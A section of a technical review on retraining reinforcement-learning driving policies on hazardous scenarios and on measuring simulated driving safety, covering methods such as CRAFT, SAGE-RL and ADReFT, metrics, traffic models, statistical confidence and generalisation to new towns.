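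The share of hazardous scenarios in training, q, affects both how fast the policy learns and how much risk it accepts. Suppose that slowing down for a pedestrian at the kerb carries a penalty of one point, hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of 100, and slowing always prevents the collision. Slowing is then the better choice if the pedestrian steps out more than 1% of the time. If pedestrians step out in one of every 1,000 encounters in ordinary traffic, a policy trained on that traffic learns to keep its speed. If half of the training encounters instead come from a library in which the pedestrian always steps out, the policy learns to slow down for every pedestrian at the kerb, even though the penalties are the same.

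### An early version: black-box verification

Black-box verification searches for failures without examining the policy's network. A program picks a scenario, runs it and records how close the car came to a crash. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure, 2022) applied this to a car following another on a straight road. Four numbers defined each scenario: the initial speeds of both cars, the gap between them, and the front car's target speed. The program searched for the scenario with the lowest time to collision (TTC) during a 25-second drive.

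Each search had 8,192 simulations per generation. A regular grid of that size would allow fewer than ten values for each of the four numbers, so it could easily miss a small dangerous region. Adaptive multilevel splitting works in stages, each with a stricter limit than the last. At each stage, it discards the safer scenarios and replaces them with variations of the riskier ones. If one scenario in ten passes each stage, four stages reach events with a probability of one in 10,000.

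After each search, PPO training resumed from the old network weights for another 300,000 steps. Half of the episodes started from ordinary random conditions and half from failures in the library, with newer failures chosen more often. When the library held three generations, the oldest supplied 8.3% of all episodes, the next 16.7% and the newest 25%.

After three rounds of retraining, Dagdanov and colleagues tested the policies on 1,000 new scenarios in which the TTC fell below five seconds:

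| Search method used for the library | Collisions in 1,000 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Regular grid | 328 |
| Random sampling | 182 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 137 |
| Cross-entropy search | 105 |
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 27 |

The quality of the search clearly mattered, but three of the search methods also helped to find the test scenarios, which may have favoured the policies trained on their results. A simple rule-based driver crashed in none of the 1,000 scenarios, so all the remaining collisions were avoidable. The rule-based driver was still safer than the best retrained policy for this narrow task.

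Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, applied the loop to recorded traffic. Their program changed the paths of other vehicles to create conflicts with the current policy and generated new conflicts as the policy improved. The retrained policy drove more safely in both ordinary and hazardous scenarios held out for testing.

### Threat-guided perturbation in GPUDrive

A sudden cut-in that is hard for a new policy may be trivial for an experienced one. In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a second network to make scenes harder for the current policy. Their system, TPSP, gives this network a description of the scene and internal features of the policy. The network selects eight objects and can change their speeds, when they appear, and the starting state of the ego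 vehicle.

To judge a change, the program runs the same policy on the original scene and the altered one. At each step it calculates a threat score between 0 and 1 from TTC, distance to other objects, distance to the road edge, collisions and leaving the road. The score for the whole drive is

ξ = C × (1 + βV) / (1 + β),

where C is the average threat over the worst few steps, V is the average change in threat from one step to the next, and β is a weight. The second network learns to maximise ξ(altered) − ξ(original).

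Suppose β is 1, the original drive has C = 0.3 and V = 0.05, and the altered drive has C = 0.8 and V = 0.1. The scores are 0.16 and 0.44, so the reward for the change is about 0.28. If a scene was already dangerous, there is no reward unless the change makes it more dangerous.

Only the network that alters scenes trains on the threat score. The driving policy learns with PPO from its usual reward, on a mixture of original and altered scenes. The share of high-threat scenes rises during training, but the paper gives no figures for it.

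With TPSP, the policy needed about half as much simulated driving as with plain PPO to reach the same level of collision avoidance. After roughly four million simulated kilometres, Hu and colleagues tested it on a difficult part of the NAVSIM v2 benchmark, which has original scenes and harder synthetic ones. On the synthetic scenes, it avoided at-fault collisions in 96.7% of cases, compared with 94.5% for SimScale, the best of the other systems. SimScale was slightly better at staying on the road (94.2% compared with 93.7%).

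These results don't show how much the targeted changes contributed. The paper also lists scores for plain PPO, random changes to scenes, and TPSP without information about the policy. All 18 scores are identical to those in another table for three unrelated systems from the benchmark's leaderboard, so at least one of the two tables is probably wrong. The learning curves are better evidence, but they compare TPSP only with plain PPO.

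### CRAFT: what happened and what could have happened

Even in hazardous scenarios, most moments of a drive contain no collision or violation, so feedback from actual outcomes is sparse. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) supplements it with an estimate of what would have happened if the policy had chosen differently. The method starts with imitation-trained policies that choose from a set of candidate paths.

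At each state the car reaches in CARLA, a simple simulation follows every candidate path for two seconds and scores its progress, safety and compliance with traffic rules. The program subtracts the average score from each path's score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If three paths score 60, 50 and −20, their relative scores are 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40, and training shifts probability towards the first two. This counterfactual reward gives the policy something to learn from even if nothing goes wrong on the path the car takes.

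The simple simulation can be wrong because its other road users don't react to the ego vehicle. They briefly hold their current controls and then slow down. A corrective reward therefore uses what happened in CARLA. It subtracts 5 points for a collision, 2 for a red-light or stop-sign violation, and 0.2 to 0.5 for leaving the road or route or entering an emergency lane. These penalties also apply to earlier decisions, with a discount factor of 0.8 per step. The corrective part of the training objective has half the weight of the counterfactual part. Another term penalises large changes from the policy's earlier behaviour.

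Chen and colleagues retrained three driving policies and compared CRAFT with PPO, REINFORCE++ (which learns from whole-drive returns) and GRPO, which used only the counterfactual scores. The table shows success rates on a modified version of Bench2Drive's 220 routes:

| Policy | Before retraining | PPO | REINFORCE++ | GRPO | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 53.64% | 53.18% | 55.00% | 55.91% | 56.36% |
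| MindDrive | 40.45% | 42.73% | 41.36% | 43.18% | 46.36% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 45.45% | 49.09% | 46.36% | 48.18% | 50.45% |

CRAFT came first each time, but it beat GRPO on HiP-AD by only one route. Each figure comes from one random seed. When the researchers tested five other policies with three seeds each, the success rate had a standard deviation of 0.45 to 0.95 percentage points, so the one-route lead could easily be chance. MindDrive's gain of 13 routes over its original version is much less likely to be chance.

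### SAGE-RL: learning from takeovers

In CRAFT, the policy has to find a better path among its own candidates, whereas in SAGE-RL an expert demonstrates one. SAGE-RL, presented in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), uses a gate that hands control to the expert during dangerous moments in training and records what the expert does.

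The gate relies on several learned models that predict the next state and the chance of a safety violation. It calculates a "fear" signal,

F = β × predicted cost + (1 − β) × uncertainty,

and hands over control when F exceeds a threshold. The threshold falls when recent predictions have been poor, which the researchers call curiosity. For example, a fear of 0.45 might stay below a threshold of 0.57 on a familiar road but exceed one of 0.33 on an unfamiliar road. The expert keeps control for a short time to prevent rapid switching.

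The policy then learns from its ordinary reward, a penalty on fear, and imitation of the expert. Each demonstration has the weight

exp(Q(expert's action) − Q(policy's action)),

where Q is the estimated return. An expert action that looks one point better gets a weight of 2.7, and one that looks a point worse gets 0.37.

The expert was another policy, not a human driver. In the main tests, it had trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It learned from human demonstrations and interventions only for a CARLA test in which a truck hid a pedestrian.

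The main comparison used recorded Waymo scenes, 400 for training and 100 for testing, each in a normal version and one with more aggressive traffic. The baselines were SAC, a similar algorithm called TD3, and FNI-RL, an earlier method that also learns a fear signal. Results on the test scenes are averages over five seeds:

| Method | Collisions, normal | Collisions, aggressive | Success, aggressive |
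|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| TD3 | 20.6% | 46.6% | 44.0% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% | 63.8% |
| SAGE-RL | 8.8% | 13.2% | 79.6% |

SAGE-RL's cars were only about 5% slower than SAC's, so lower speed is unlikely to explain most of the improvement. But SAGE-RL had help from a second trained policy, and the comparison does not include a score for that policy alone, so it is unclear how much of SAGE-RL's behavior was copied from that policy rather than learned independently.

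In trials with a small wheeled robot, SAGE-RL reached its goal in all 80 attempts, compared with 70 for the best alternative, HG-DAgger, which learns from expert corrections. When an obstacle crossed the robot's path, the expert usually stopped abruptly, but the retrained policy eventually learned to pass behind the obstacle.

### ADReFT: repairing decisions without retraining the driver

A manufacturer may be unable or unwilling to retrain a finished driving system. *ADReFT* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) leaves the system unchanged and trains a separate module on its failures. One part of the module scores the danger of the current scene and proposed action, and another picks one of ten throttle or brake levels. The module acts as a hazard gate, overriding the driving system only if the danger score is above a threshold and the action it picked is more cautious.

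Training has two stages. In the first, a program labels a moment as dangerous if an obstacle is less than one metre away or a collision follows within three seconds, and the module learns to brake fully at such moments. In the second, the module learns through Q-learning to make smaller corrections where they are enough, with a penalty of 10 for a collision.

Cheng and colleagues tested the module on two systems in CARLA: Roach, a learned driver, and Pylot, which has separate modules for prediction, planning and control. For each system they used 200 scenarios that had ended in a collision and 200 that had gone well:

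| Gate | Roach: collisions prevented | Roach: new failures | Pylot: collisions prevented | Pylot: new failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC rule | 58.0% | 3.0% | 42.0% | 1.5% |
| Braking in unfamiliar scenes | 56.5% | 7.5% | 34.5% | 4.5% |
| ADReFT | 90.5% | 5.5% | 78.5% | 2.5% |

The second training stage cut Roach's new failures from 12.0% to 5.5%. Training with Q-learning alone prevented only 36.5% of collisions, because the module learned to intervene as little as possible.

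Half of these test scenarios were known failures, so the results understate how much the new failures would matter on the road. If Roach crashes on a fraction p of its drives, the module prevents crashes on 0.905p of drives and causes them on 0.055(1 − p). These are equal when p is about 5.7%, so if the same rates held in ordinary traffic, a version of Roach that crashed less often than that would be safer without the module. The rate of new failures might be lower in easier traffic, but it would have to be extremely low for the module to help a car that rarely crashes.

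The module also had exact information about surrounding objects, and it cannot steer. Unlike retraining, it can't make the original system forget anything, but it also can't teach that system to avoid the danger, as retraining behind a safety filter can.

### Scenarios that no driver could survive

A scenario search that rewards crashes can place a car directly in front of the ego vehicle, so that every action ends in a collision. Unless the crash penalty depends on impact speed, the policy learns almost nothing from such a scenario about how to respond, and may even learn to avoid driving.

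Chen and colleagues found a related fault in one Bench2Drive route, where traffic could create an invalid scene before the policy had made any meaningful decision. They changed the traffic's speed before using the route.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) gives a simple test for such cases. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the two seconds before it, the car had at least five metres of space to the side or more clear road ahead than

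v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres.

At 15 m/s that is 18.8 metres. The formula leaves out reaction time, so it will label as avoidable some collisions that a real car could not have prevented.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) puts an expert controller in the ego vehicle and keeps only the scenarios it can solve. *SaFeR* (2026) instead uses a learned estimate of the set of states from which a collision is still avoidable, which is similar to the largest safe set. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, training on solvable scenarios produced better policies than training on unrestricted attacks. The full method also favoured scenarios from which the policy could currently learn. It reached its safety targets with 59% of the baseline's training steps, but the final policy still crashed in 31.37% of adversarial scenarios and 11.80% of normal ones.

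A solvable scenario can still be useless for training if the policy never tries the solution. Theodoridis and colleagues found that only 1.3% of edited hazard scenes yielded a safe plan that training would reinforce, even with 32 attempts per scene. Demonstrations like those in SAGE-RL could help because the policy wouldn't have to find the safe action by chance.

### Lost skills and excessive caution

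Retraining can improve one skill at the expense of another. After retraining with CRAFT, HiP-AD's success rate rose from 63.3% to 73.3% in emergency-braking scenarios but fell from 46.3% to 40.0% in merging. SparseDriveV2 also improved at emergency braking, while its merging success rate fell from 43.8% to 40.0%. MindDrive improved at both.

Training on hazardous scenarios doesn't have to make ordinary driving worse. SAGE-RL had fewer collisions than its baselines in both normal and aggressive scenes. *Adv-BMT* (2025) reports that training on generated collisions improved driving in both replayed traffic and new collision scenarios. Its generated hazards involved only vehicles, not pedestrians or cyclists.

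Retraining on hazardous scenarios for too long can teach a policy to stop and not move again. *ScenePilot* (2026) treats this as a known problem and addresses it by testing saved versions of the policy every 50 rounds and reporting the best one. This avoids reporting a policy that no longer drives, but choosing the best version on the same scenarios used for the final score inflates that score. Using a separate set of scenarios to choose the version would remove that bias.

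### Improvement only on familiar hazards

A policy may learn to handle the hazards in its training library without learning to handle others. In *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026), retraining cut failures on the scenarios used for tuning by 100% at one setting and 42.84% at another, but on separate scenarios by only 30% to 37.5%. The policy also accelerated much less in the separate scenarios, so part of the improvement there may have come from driving more cautiously overall.

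CRAFT's gains shrank even more when the training and test scenarios differed. SparseDriveV2 completed 11 more of Bench2Drive's 220 routes after training on that benchmark's scenarios, but only two more after training on a different set, LEAD. A policy trained on Bench2Drive completed no more routes than before on another benchmark, Longest6 v2, though its driving score rose by 2.18 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy drives more conservatively in unfamiliar scenarios.

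*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains the policy on eight routes for each type of scenario and tests it on the other two, so the test covers familiar types of hazard on new roads. A stricter evaluation would exclude one type of hazard from training, such as crossing cyclists, and then test only on that type.

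## Measuring safety in a simulator

The tests described so far differ in what they count, how the other traffic behaves and how many policies they train. Each of these choices can change which policy looks safer.

### What to count

A collision count needs a denominator, which can be episodes, kilometres or hours. Speed at impact measures how hard the collisions are. Route completion is the share of the planned route that the car covers, and success rate is the share of episodes in which it arrives without breaking the test's rules. The number of gate firings is the number of times the gate intervenes. Fewer firings can mean that the policy avoids danger earlier or that the gate misses more of it.

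The invented results below are for two policies that each drove 100 episodes on one-kilometre routes. Policy A stood still most of the time.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 20 km | 90 km | |
| Driving time | 4 hours | 3 hours | |
| Collisions per episode | 0.04 | 0.09 | A |
| Collisions per kilometre | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |
| Collisions per hour | 1.0 | 3.0 | A |
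| Speed at impact | 6 km/h | 18 km/h | A |
| Route completion | 20% | 90% | B |
| Success rate | 15% | 85% | B |
| Gate firings per episode | 0.6 | 1.8 | A |
| Gate firings per kilometre | 3.0 | 2.0 | B |

Collisions per hour favour a car that waits, because waiting adds time without adding much risk. Collisions per kilometre are closer to the risk of making a trip, which is what a passenger cares about, but they don't account for severity. If damage grows with the square of impact speed, policy B does 4.5 times as much damage per kilometre as policy A, although it collides half as often.

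Measures with the same name can also differ between tests. In the documentation for Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive*, the collision rate is the share of vehicles that hit another vehicle at least once. The rule for success depends on what the car does after reaching its goal. In one mode the car stops there, and any collision during the episode counts as a failure. In the default mode the car returns to its starting point, all other vehicles disappear, and later collisions don't affect the score. When a car receives several goals, it can miss one if it has two, but must reach all of them if it has three or four.

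Combined scores hide trade-offs. CARLA's driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty for infractions, so a car that covers half its route without infractions can score the same as one that finishes with several. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two planners whose driving scores differed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the separate components showed that one planner made more progress and the other drove more safely.

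*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) compared the driving score with decision accuracy, which measures whether a car chooses correctly between stopping and continuing. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score, 71.8, but the lowest decision accuracy of any driving system, 0.26. TransFuser++, which stopped at every blocked gap in one set of tests, had the lowest driving score, 59.5, but a decision accuracy of 0.49.

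### Why cost needs a distance

A parked car meets any cost budget, so a low cost means little unless the car also drove. In Tetteh and Fleming's racing tests, average cost and distance driven had a correlation of 0.98 across six training methods. No policy finished even one stage of the track, so a low cost often meant that the car had barely moved.

Distance explained only part of the difference in cost. Plain PPO drove about 2.5 times as far as the version of VLM-Safe-RL in this test, but its cost was about 22 times as high. The strong correlation between cost and distance came mainly from two methods that drove far and crashed often. Across 950 individual episodes, the correlation was only 0.38.

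Dividing cost by distance helps, but it treats every kilometre as equally dangerous. On this track, barriers were about ten times as common near the checkpoints as elsewhere, so a car that stopped early may never have reached the hardest parts. A fairer comparison would use only the stretch of road both policies covered, and report separately how often each went beyond it.

### What the other traffic does

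Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes eight metres in front of a car that is travelling 5 m/s faster. Under log replay, the other car keeps going and hits it 1.6 seconds later. A simulated driver who reacts instantly can avoid the collision by braking at 1.6 m/s². A driver who takes one second to react has three metres left and must brake at 4.2 m/s². After 1.5 seconds only half a metre is left, and no ordinary car can brake hard enough. The same lane change can be a crash, a near miss or a minor inconvenience, depending on how the simulator models the other driver.

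*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly log replay can fail when the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. The researchers took 2,636 scenes from nuPlan and gave the ego vehicle a different but feasible path, such as another turn, a lane change or a different speed. They chose paths that conflicted with the recorded traffic but left other drivers a reasonable way to avoid a collision. When the other traffic replayed its recorded motion, the ego vehicle collided in 83.46% of scenes. This shows that many replay collisions can come from traffic that cannot yield, but it isn't the error rate of an ordinary log-replay test, because the researchers selected the scenes for conflict.

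Log replay can also hide a policy's mistakes. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, that driver's replayed car slows down at the same moment under any policy, even one that would have forced its way in. A policy trained on the same recordings can learn where those gaps will open.

Reactive traffic can hide dangerous lane changes when the simulated cars behind always brake in time. The test then records no collision, although real drivers might have braked too late. Measuring how hard other vehicles had to brake would reveal many of these cases.

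Simple reactive traffic can also yield too little. The Intelligent Driver Model, a common rule for simulated cars, sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. It doesn't respond properly to vehicles approaching from the side. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, found that cars using it often behave uncooperatively at junctions. They ran the same planner in different kinds of traffic:

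| Traffic | Collisions involving the ego vehicle | Vehicles leaving the road |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 1.53% | 4.36% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 2.33% | 0% |
| Learned reactive traffic | 1.45% | 4.79% |

The rule-based traffic never left the road but collided with the ego vehicle most often. The learned traffic matched recorded driving more closely, though only the vehicles that interacted most strongly with the ego vehicle reacted, and the rest followed their recordings.

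Zhang and colleagues point out that when one learned traffic model controls every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, it can coordinate them to avoid each other. When a separate policy drives the ego vehicle, the model's predictions about that vehicle can be wrong, which makes collisions more likely.

The appearance of other vehicles can affect closed-loop results. *RECAST* (2026) kept the planner and the positions of other road users the same, changed only how the simulator drew those road users, and got different results. Some failures may therefore come from image errors.

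A wrong setting can mean that a single ego vehicle is tested only among stationary traffic. In PufferDrive, vehicles that the policy doesn't control stand still by default and follow their recorded trajectories only if the user marks them.

### How many episodes are enough

If the probability of a crash in one episode is p, the probability that 500 independent episodes contain no crash is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.6%. A higher crash rate would produce at least one crash in more than 95% of such tests, so 0.6% is the 95% upper bound on p if no crash occurs. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of episodes when none contains a crash.

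| Crashes in 500 episodes | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

On one-kilometre routes, a perfect result in 500 episodes is still compatible with a crash every 167 kilometres.

The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. If a test repeats ten routes 50 times each, and the route determines whether the car crashes, the test contains only ten independent observations, and the upper bound is 26%. In practice, repeats usually add some information. *Beyond Infraction Scores* reports that CARLA can give different results even with the same traffic seed, and therefore treats each run as a separate random draw.

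The same reasoning applies to hours of driving. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives T ≈ 3/λ, so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one failure per 10 million hours takes about 30 million hours without a failure. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 47 million hours.

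This is a realistic target for fatal crashes. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, want evidence of no more than one fatality per 10 million to 100 million hours, roughly ten times stricter than the human rate. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) does a similar calculation in miles and finds that showing a failure rate half that of its human baseline takes 844 million failure-free miles, including a safety factor of two.

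PufferDrive runs 320,000 steps per second, with ten steps for each simulated second, so it could simulate 30 million hours of driving in 39 days. But those hours would cover only PufferDrive's traffic, without camera images or sensor faults. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that a count of simulated miles has no technical value unless the manufacturer explains how those miles correspond to real ones and shows which roads, weather and traffic they cover.

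### Training runs as the unit of comparison

A training seed is a number that determines a program's random choices, such as the network's starting weights and the actions it tries. The same method can produce quite different policies with different seeds, so testing one policy on 10,000 episodes measures that policy precisely but gives little information about the policies the method would produce with other seeds.

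Tetteh and Fleming obtained an unplanned measurement of this variation. They trained a second set of VLM-Safe-RL policies to test new gate settings, but the settings never took effect in MetaDrive. The two sets were therefore identically configured:

| Setting | Catastrophic episodes, first set | Catastrophic episodes, second set | Range across individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32.7% | 25.2% | 8% to 50% |
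| Medium | 28.0% | 21.2% | 6% to 44% |
| Hard | 19.4% | 27.6% | 0% to 48% |

The sets differed by 7 to 8 percentage points with no change in method. On Hard, results for the four seeds used in both sets differed by 11.5 points on average, so reusing a seed didn't reproduce the result. Tetteh and Fleming reported that their method improved results on Hard by 12.2 points, only slightly more than that difference.

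Counting episodes instead of training runs makes such results look more certain than they are. Suppose a researcher compares two methods with ten training runs each and tests every policy on 50 episodes. If about a quarter of episodes are catastrophic, treating all 500 episodes per method as independent gives a 95% margin of about 5 points on the difference between the methods. But the catastrophic rates of individual runs on Hard had a standard deviation of 13.1 points. Treating each run as one sample therefore gives a margin of about 11 points, and reducing it to 5 would take more than 50 runs per method.

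Very small comparisons cannot provide strong evidence. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even a result in which all three runs of a given method beat all three of the other would occur by chance one time in 20.

Closed-loop benchmark scores also vary with the training seed. In *MOVER* (2026), the baseline system successfully completed 172 of 220 routes with one seed and 167 with another. A new method that gains one or two routes from a single training run may therefore be no better than the baseline.

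The choice of baseline can affect a comparison more than the seed does. In the racing tests, 8.0% of VLM-Safe-RL's episodes were catastrophic. The rates for two versions of ordinary PPO with a Lagrange multiplier were 2.5% and 18.3%, so VLM-Safe-RL looked worse than the first and better than the second. The two versions differed in their training settings as well as their seeds.

A faulty run can also distort an average. Tetteh and Fleming left out one racing run that had saved only its untrained starting policy, because including it would have raised the method's average cost from 21.6 to 117.1.

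### When test scenarios come from training

Tetteh and Fleming tested their MetaDrive policies only on scenarios from the training pool. That pool held 10,000 scenarios, numbered 0 to 9,999. They requested scenarios 10,000 to 10,049 for testing, but the evaluation program divided each number by the pool size and used the remainder, so request 10,000 loaded scenario 0 and request 10,049 loaded scenario 49.

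They didn't record which scenarios each policy was trained on, so the actual overlap with the test scenarios is unknown. Training lasted one million steps and an episode lasted at most 1,000, so each policy drove at least 1,000 episodes. If the program chose scenarios at random, at least about five of the 50 test scenarios would have appeared in training. The overlap may not have raised the scores much, and it matters less for comparing the two methods because it affected both.

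A researcher can check for this by recording both the scenario requested and the one the simulator loads. A quick test is to load scenarios 0 and 10,000 and compare their maps. For a fuller check, a program can compute a fingerprint of each scenario's road map and starting vehicle positions, then search for matches between the training and test sets.

The roads and vehicles need separate fingerprints because MetaDrive can generate new traffic at every reset, even when the scenario number stays the same. Tetteh and Fleming also found that a simulator carried information from one episode to the next, so the order of the tests could affect the results. They fixed the traffic and started a new simulator for each episode. Five repeated episodes then gave identical results.

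In the earlier evaluation, VLM-Safe-RL appeared to reduce the rate of catastrophic episodes on Medium from 41% to 26%. Under the corrected procedure, the rates were 26% for the baseline and 28% for VLM-Safe-RL. The two evaluations also used different policies and numbers of episodes, so the corrections may not explain the whole change.

### ReactBench-AD: adding a hazard to a real scene

Accurate statistics don't help if the test contains few hazards. In ReactBench-AD, the November 2026 benchmark by Theodoridis and colleagues, each test is a pair of scenes that differ only in the hazard.

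The researchers start with a recorded drive and find where the ego vehicle's front bumper will be after 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. They place a 3D model of a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car at that point. A program draws the object into every relevant camera view and earlier frame, adds a shadow at its base and hides any part that real objects would block, leaving all other pixels unchanged. The benchmark has 3,228 scenes from the NAVSIM dataset and 1,045 from an NVIDIA dataset, with the ego vehicle travelling at 5 to 40 km/h.

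The program scores the plans for both scenes as if the hazard were present. The plan for the original scene shows what would happen if the model ignored the hazard, so the difference between the scores measures its reaction. For hazards two seconds ahead in the NAVSIM scenes, the share of safe plans rose by the following amounts:

| Model | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
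| Alpamayo 2 | 12.3 points | 22.4 points |
| DriveWAM | 2.1 points | 5.6 points |
| AutoVLA | 1.0 point | 3.3 points |
| SimWAM | 0.7 points | 2.3 points |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 points | 1.9 points |

The bottom four models barely slowed down either. When both plans led to a collision, showing them the hazard reduced their average speed at contact by less than 2 km/h. In scenes with a crossing pedestrian, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans changed by less than five centimetres on average.

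ReCogDrive trains in three stages, the last of which uses reinforcement learning. Across these stages, its score on the standard NAVSIM test of ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 86.5 to 90.8, but at speeds below 20 km/h, its improvement in response to a stationary car fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 to 3.3. The standard test contains few emergencies, so a model can improve its score while getting worse at handling them.

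Theodoridis and colleagues also examined whether adding edited scenes to reinforcement learning would help. ReCogDrive uses a form of GRPO, which samples several plans for a scene and compares their rewards. If all the plans receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that scene. The researchers used the imitation-trained version, from which reinforcement learning would start, to sample plans for 300 hazardous scenes. With the usual eight plans per scene, 12.7% of scenes produced a learning signal. With 32 plans this rose to 26.3%, but only the 1.3% of scenes mentioned earlier would have reinforced a safe plan. Scenes with a stationary car produced no signal.

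Many of the other signals would have trained the policy toward the wrong behavior. The reward was based on the car's simulated movement, and the simulated car sometimes missed or only grazed the pedestrian even though the planned path went through them.

The researchers therefore trained the model on examples of safe stops. They kept the recorded path but changed its speed so that the car stopped one metre before the hazard, braking at no more than 8 m/s². The training data also included scenes with the same objects beside the path, so that the model wouldn't brake for every edited image, and an equal number of unedited scenes. After 276 training steps, seeing the hazard raised the share of safe plans by 41.4 points, averaged over all distances, compared with 0.5 points before training. The ordinary driving score fell from 86.2 to 86.0.

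The learned reaction carried over to other hazards. The improvement was 28.1 points for animals, which were absent from training. The share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2% on unedited images of real stationary vehicles. For those images, the researchers changed only the speed and past movement reported to the model, so that the car appeared to be approaching too fast.

The benchmark is open-loop, so it scores a single plan without letting the car drive it. A model that would brake in its next plan gets no credit for that. The inserted objects aren't fully realistic, but that is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak reactions, because three of the models also produced plans that hit real stationary vehicles in at least 99% of cases when the collision was at most 1.5 seconds away.

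### Why NVIDIA combines simulation with road tests and fleet data

Topan and colleagues consider simulation essential because no test fleet can drive enough hours to demonstrate the required safety. NVIDIA sells some of the simulation tools they recommend, so it has a commercial interest in that argument. But Topan and colleagues' framework also requires road tests before release and monitoring of customers' cars afterwards.

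Engineers need road recordings to learn which situations occur and how often. One of the framework's example requirements allows one serious traffic conflict at junctions per 20,000 hours of use. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 60,000 hours without such a conflict, and the hours must match where and when customers drive. A sample with too much motorway driving would provide little evidence about junctions. Engineers can then extract the junction scenes and simulate only those, which requires much less simulation. They can also alter recordings to create rare hazards, for example by adding a vehicle that blocks the view.

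Engineers also use road drives to check the simulator. They repeat a recorded drive in simulation with the same vehicle, software and sensor inputs, then compare the results. Any difference measures the simulator's error for that drive. Agreement is weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate once a retrained policy leaves the recorded path, because the recording doesn't show how other drivers would have responded.

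The right simulator depends on the safety claim being tested. A junction test needs realistic sensor data and a closed loop, because the car's actions affect other traffic. To count false activations of an emergency brake, engineers can replay recorded sensor data, since any unnecessary activation is a failure whatever happens next. One example requirement allows one false activation at high speed per 10,000 hours. For a gate that makes ten checks a second, that is one false activation in 360 million checks.

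Customers' cars eventually cover far more distance than a development fleet. Engineers can use their data to check whether the test conditions matched real use and whether failures occur as often as predicted. They also need to look at who is harmed, because a low average risk can hide a high risk for one group. Topan and colleagues cite the example of a system that is safer than human drivers overall but causes most of its accidents by hitting pedestrians in high-visibility vests. Data from customers' cars can reveal such a pattern, but only after customers have started using the system.

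## Whether safety carries over to new roads, traffic, simulators and vehicles

A car that is safe in one simulated town may not be safe in another. The gate may miss hazards that look different there, the policy may drive worse, or both may happen. Each problem has a different remedy, so a test has to measure them separately.

### Detection, driving skill and the two together

Suppose that in the training town the policy gets into a situation it can't handle about once every 10 km. The gate detects 95% of these situations and always prevents the crash when it does, so the car crashes once every 200 km. Here is what could happen in a new town:

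| Change in the new town | Dangerous situations per km | Share the gate misses | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5% | 200 km |
| Gate detects less | 0.1 | 20% | 50 km |
| Policy drives worse | 0.4 | 5% | 50 km |
| Both | 0.4 | 20% | 12.5 km |

A crash count can't show whether the gate or the policy got worse, because either change leads to one crash every 50 km. When both get worse, the effects multiply. The actual crash rate could be even higher, because the same fog or unfamiliar junction can cause errors in both, and a policy that relies on its gate has little protection when the gate misses something.

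Some systems use their gate only in training. Testing such a system in a new town shows whether the policy still drives with the caution it learned from the gate, but doesn't measure how well the gate detects danger.

### DriveVLM-RL in four new towns

Huang and colleagues trained DriveVLM-RL, one of these systems, in CARLA's Town 2 and tested it in Towns 1, 3, 4 and 5 without further training. They did the same with VLM-RL and with ChatScene-PPO, the policy from the earlier comparisons that was rewarded for smooth driving.

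All three policies failed on most routes in the four new towns. On average, ChatScene-PPO succeeded on 14.3% of routes, VLM-RL on 6.8% and DriveVLM-RL on 5.8%; DriveVLM-RL had succeeded on 57% in its training town. If each policy's three training runs were tested on ten routes per town, these rates would correspond to about 17, 8 and 7 successes in 120 drives, so VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL would differ by only one drive.

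Speed at impact gives a different ranking. DriveVLM-RL averaged 4.93 km/h across the new towns, compared with 11.04 km/h for VLM-RL and 10.84 km/h for ChatScene-PPO, and it had the lowest figure in every town:

| Town | Collisions per episode, VLM-RL | Collisions per episode, DriveVLM-RL | Speed at impact, VLM-RL | Speed at impact, DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (training) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10.09 km/h | 1.75 km/h |
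| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 10.64 km/h | 1.59 km/h |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 18.20 km/h | 10.97 km/h |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 8.54 km/h | 3.57 km/h |
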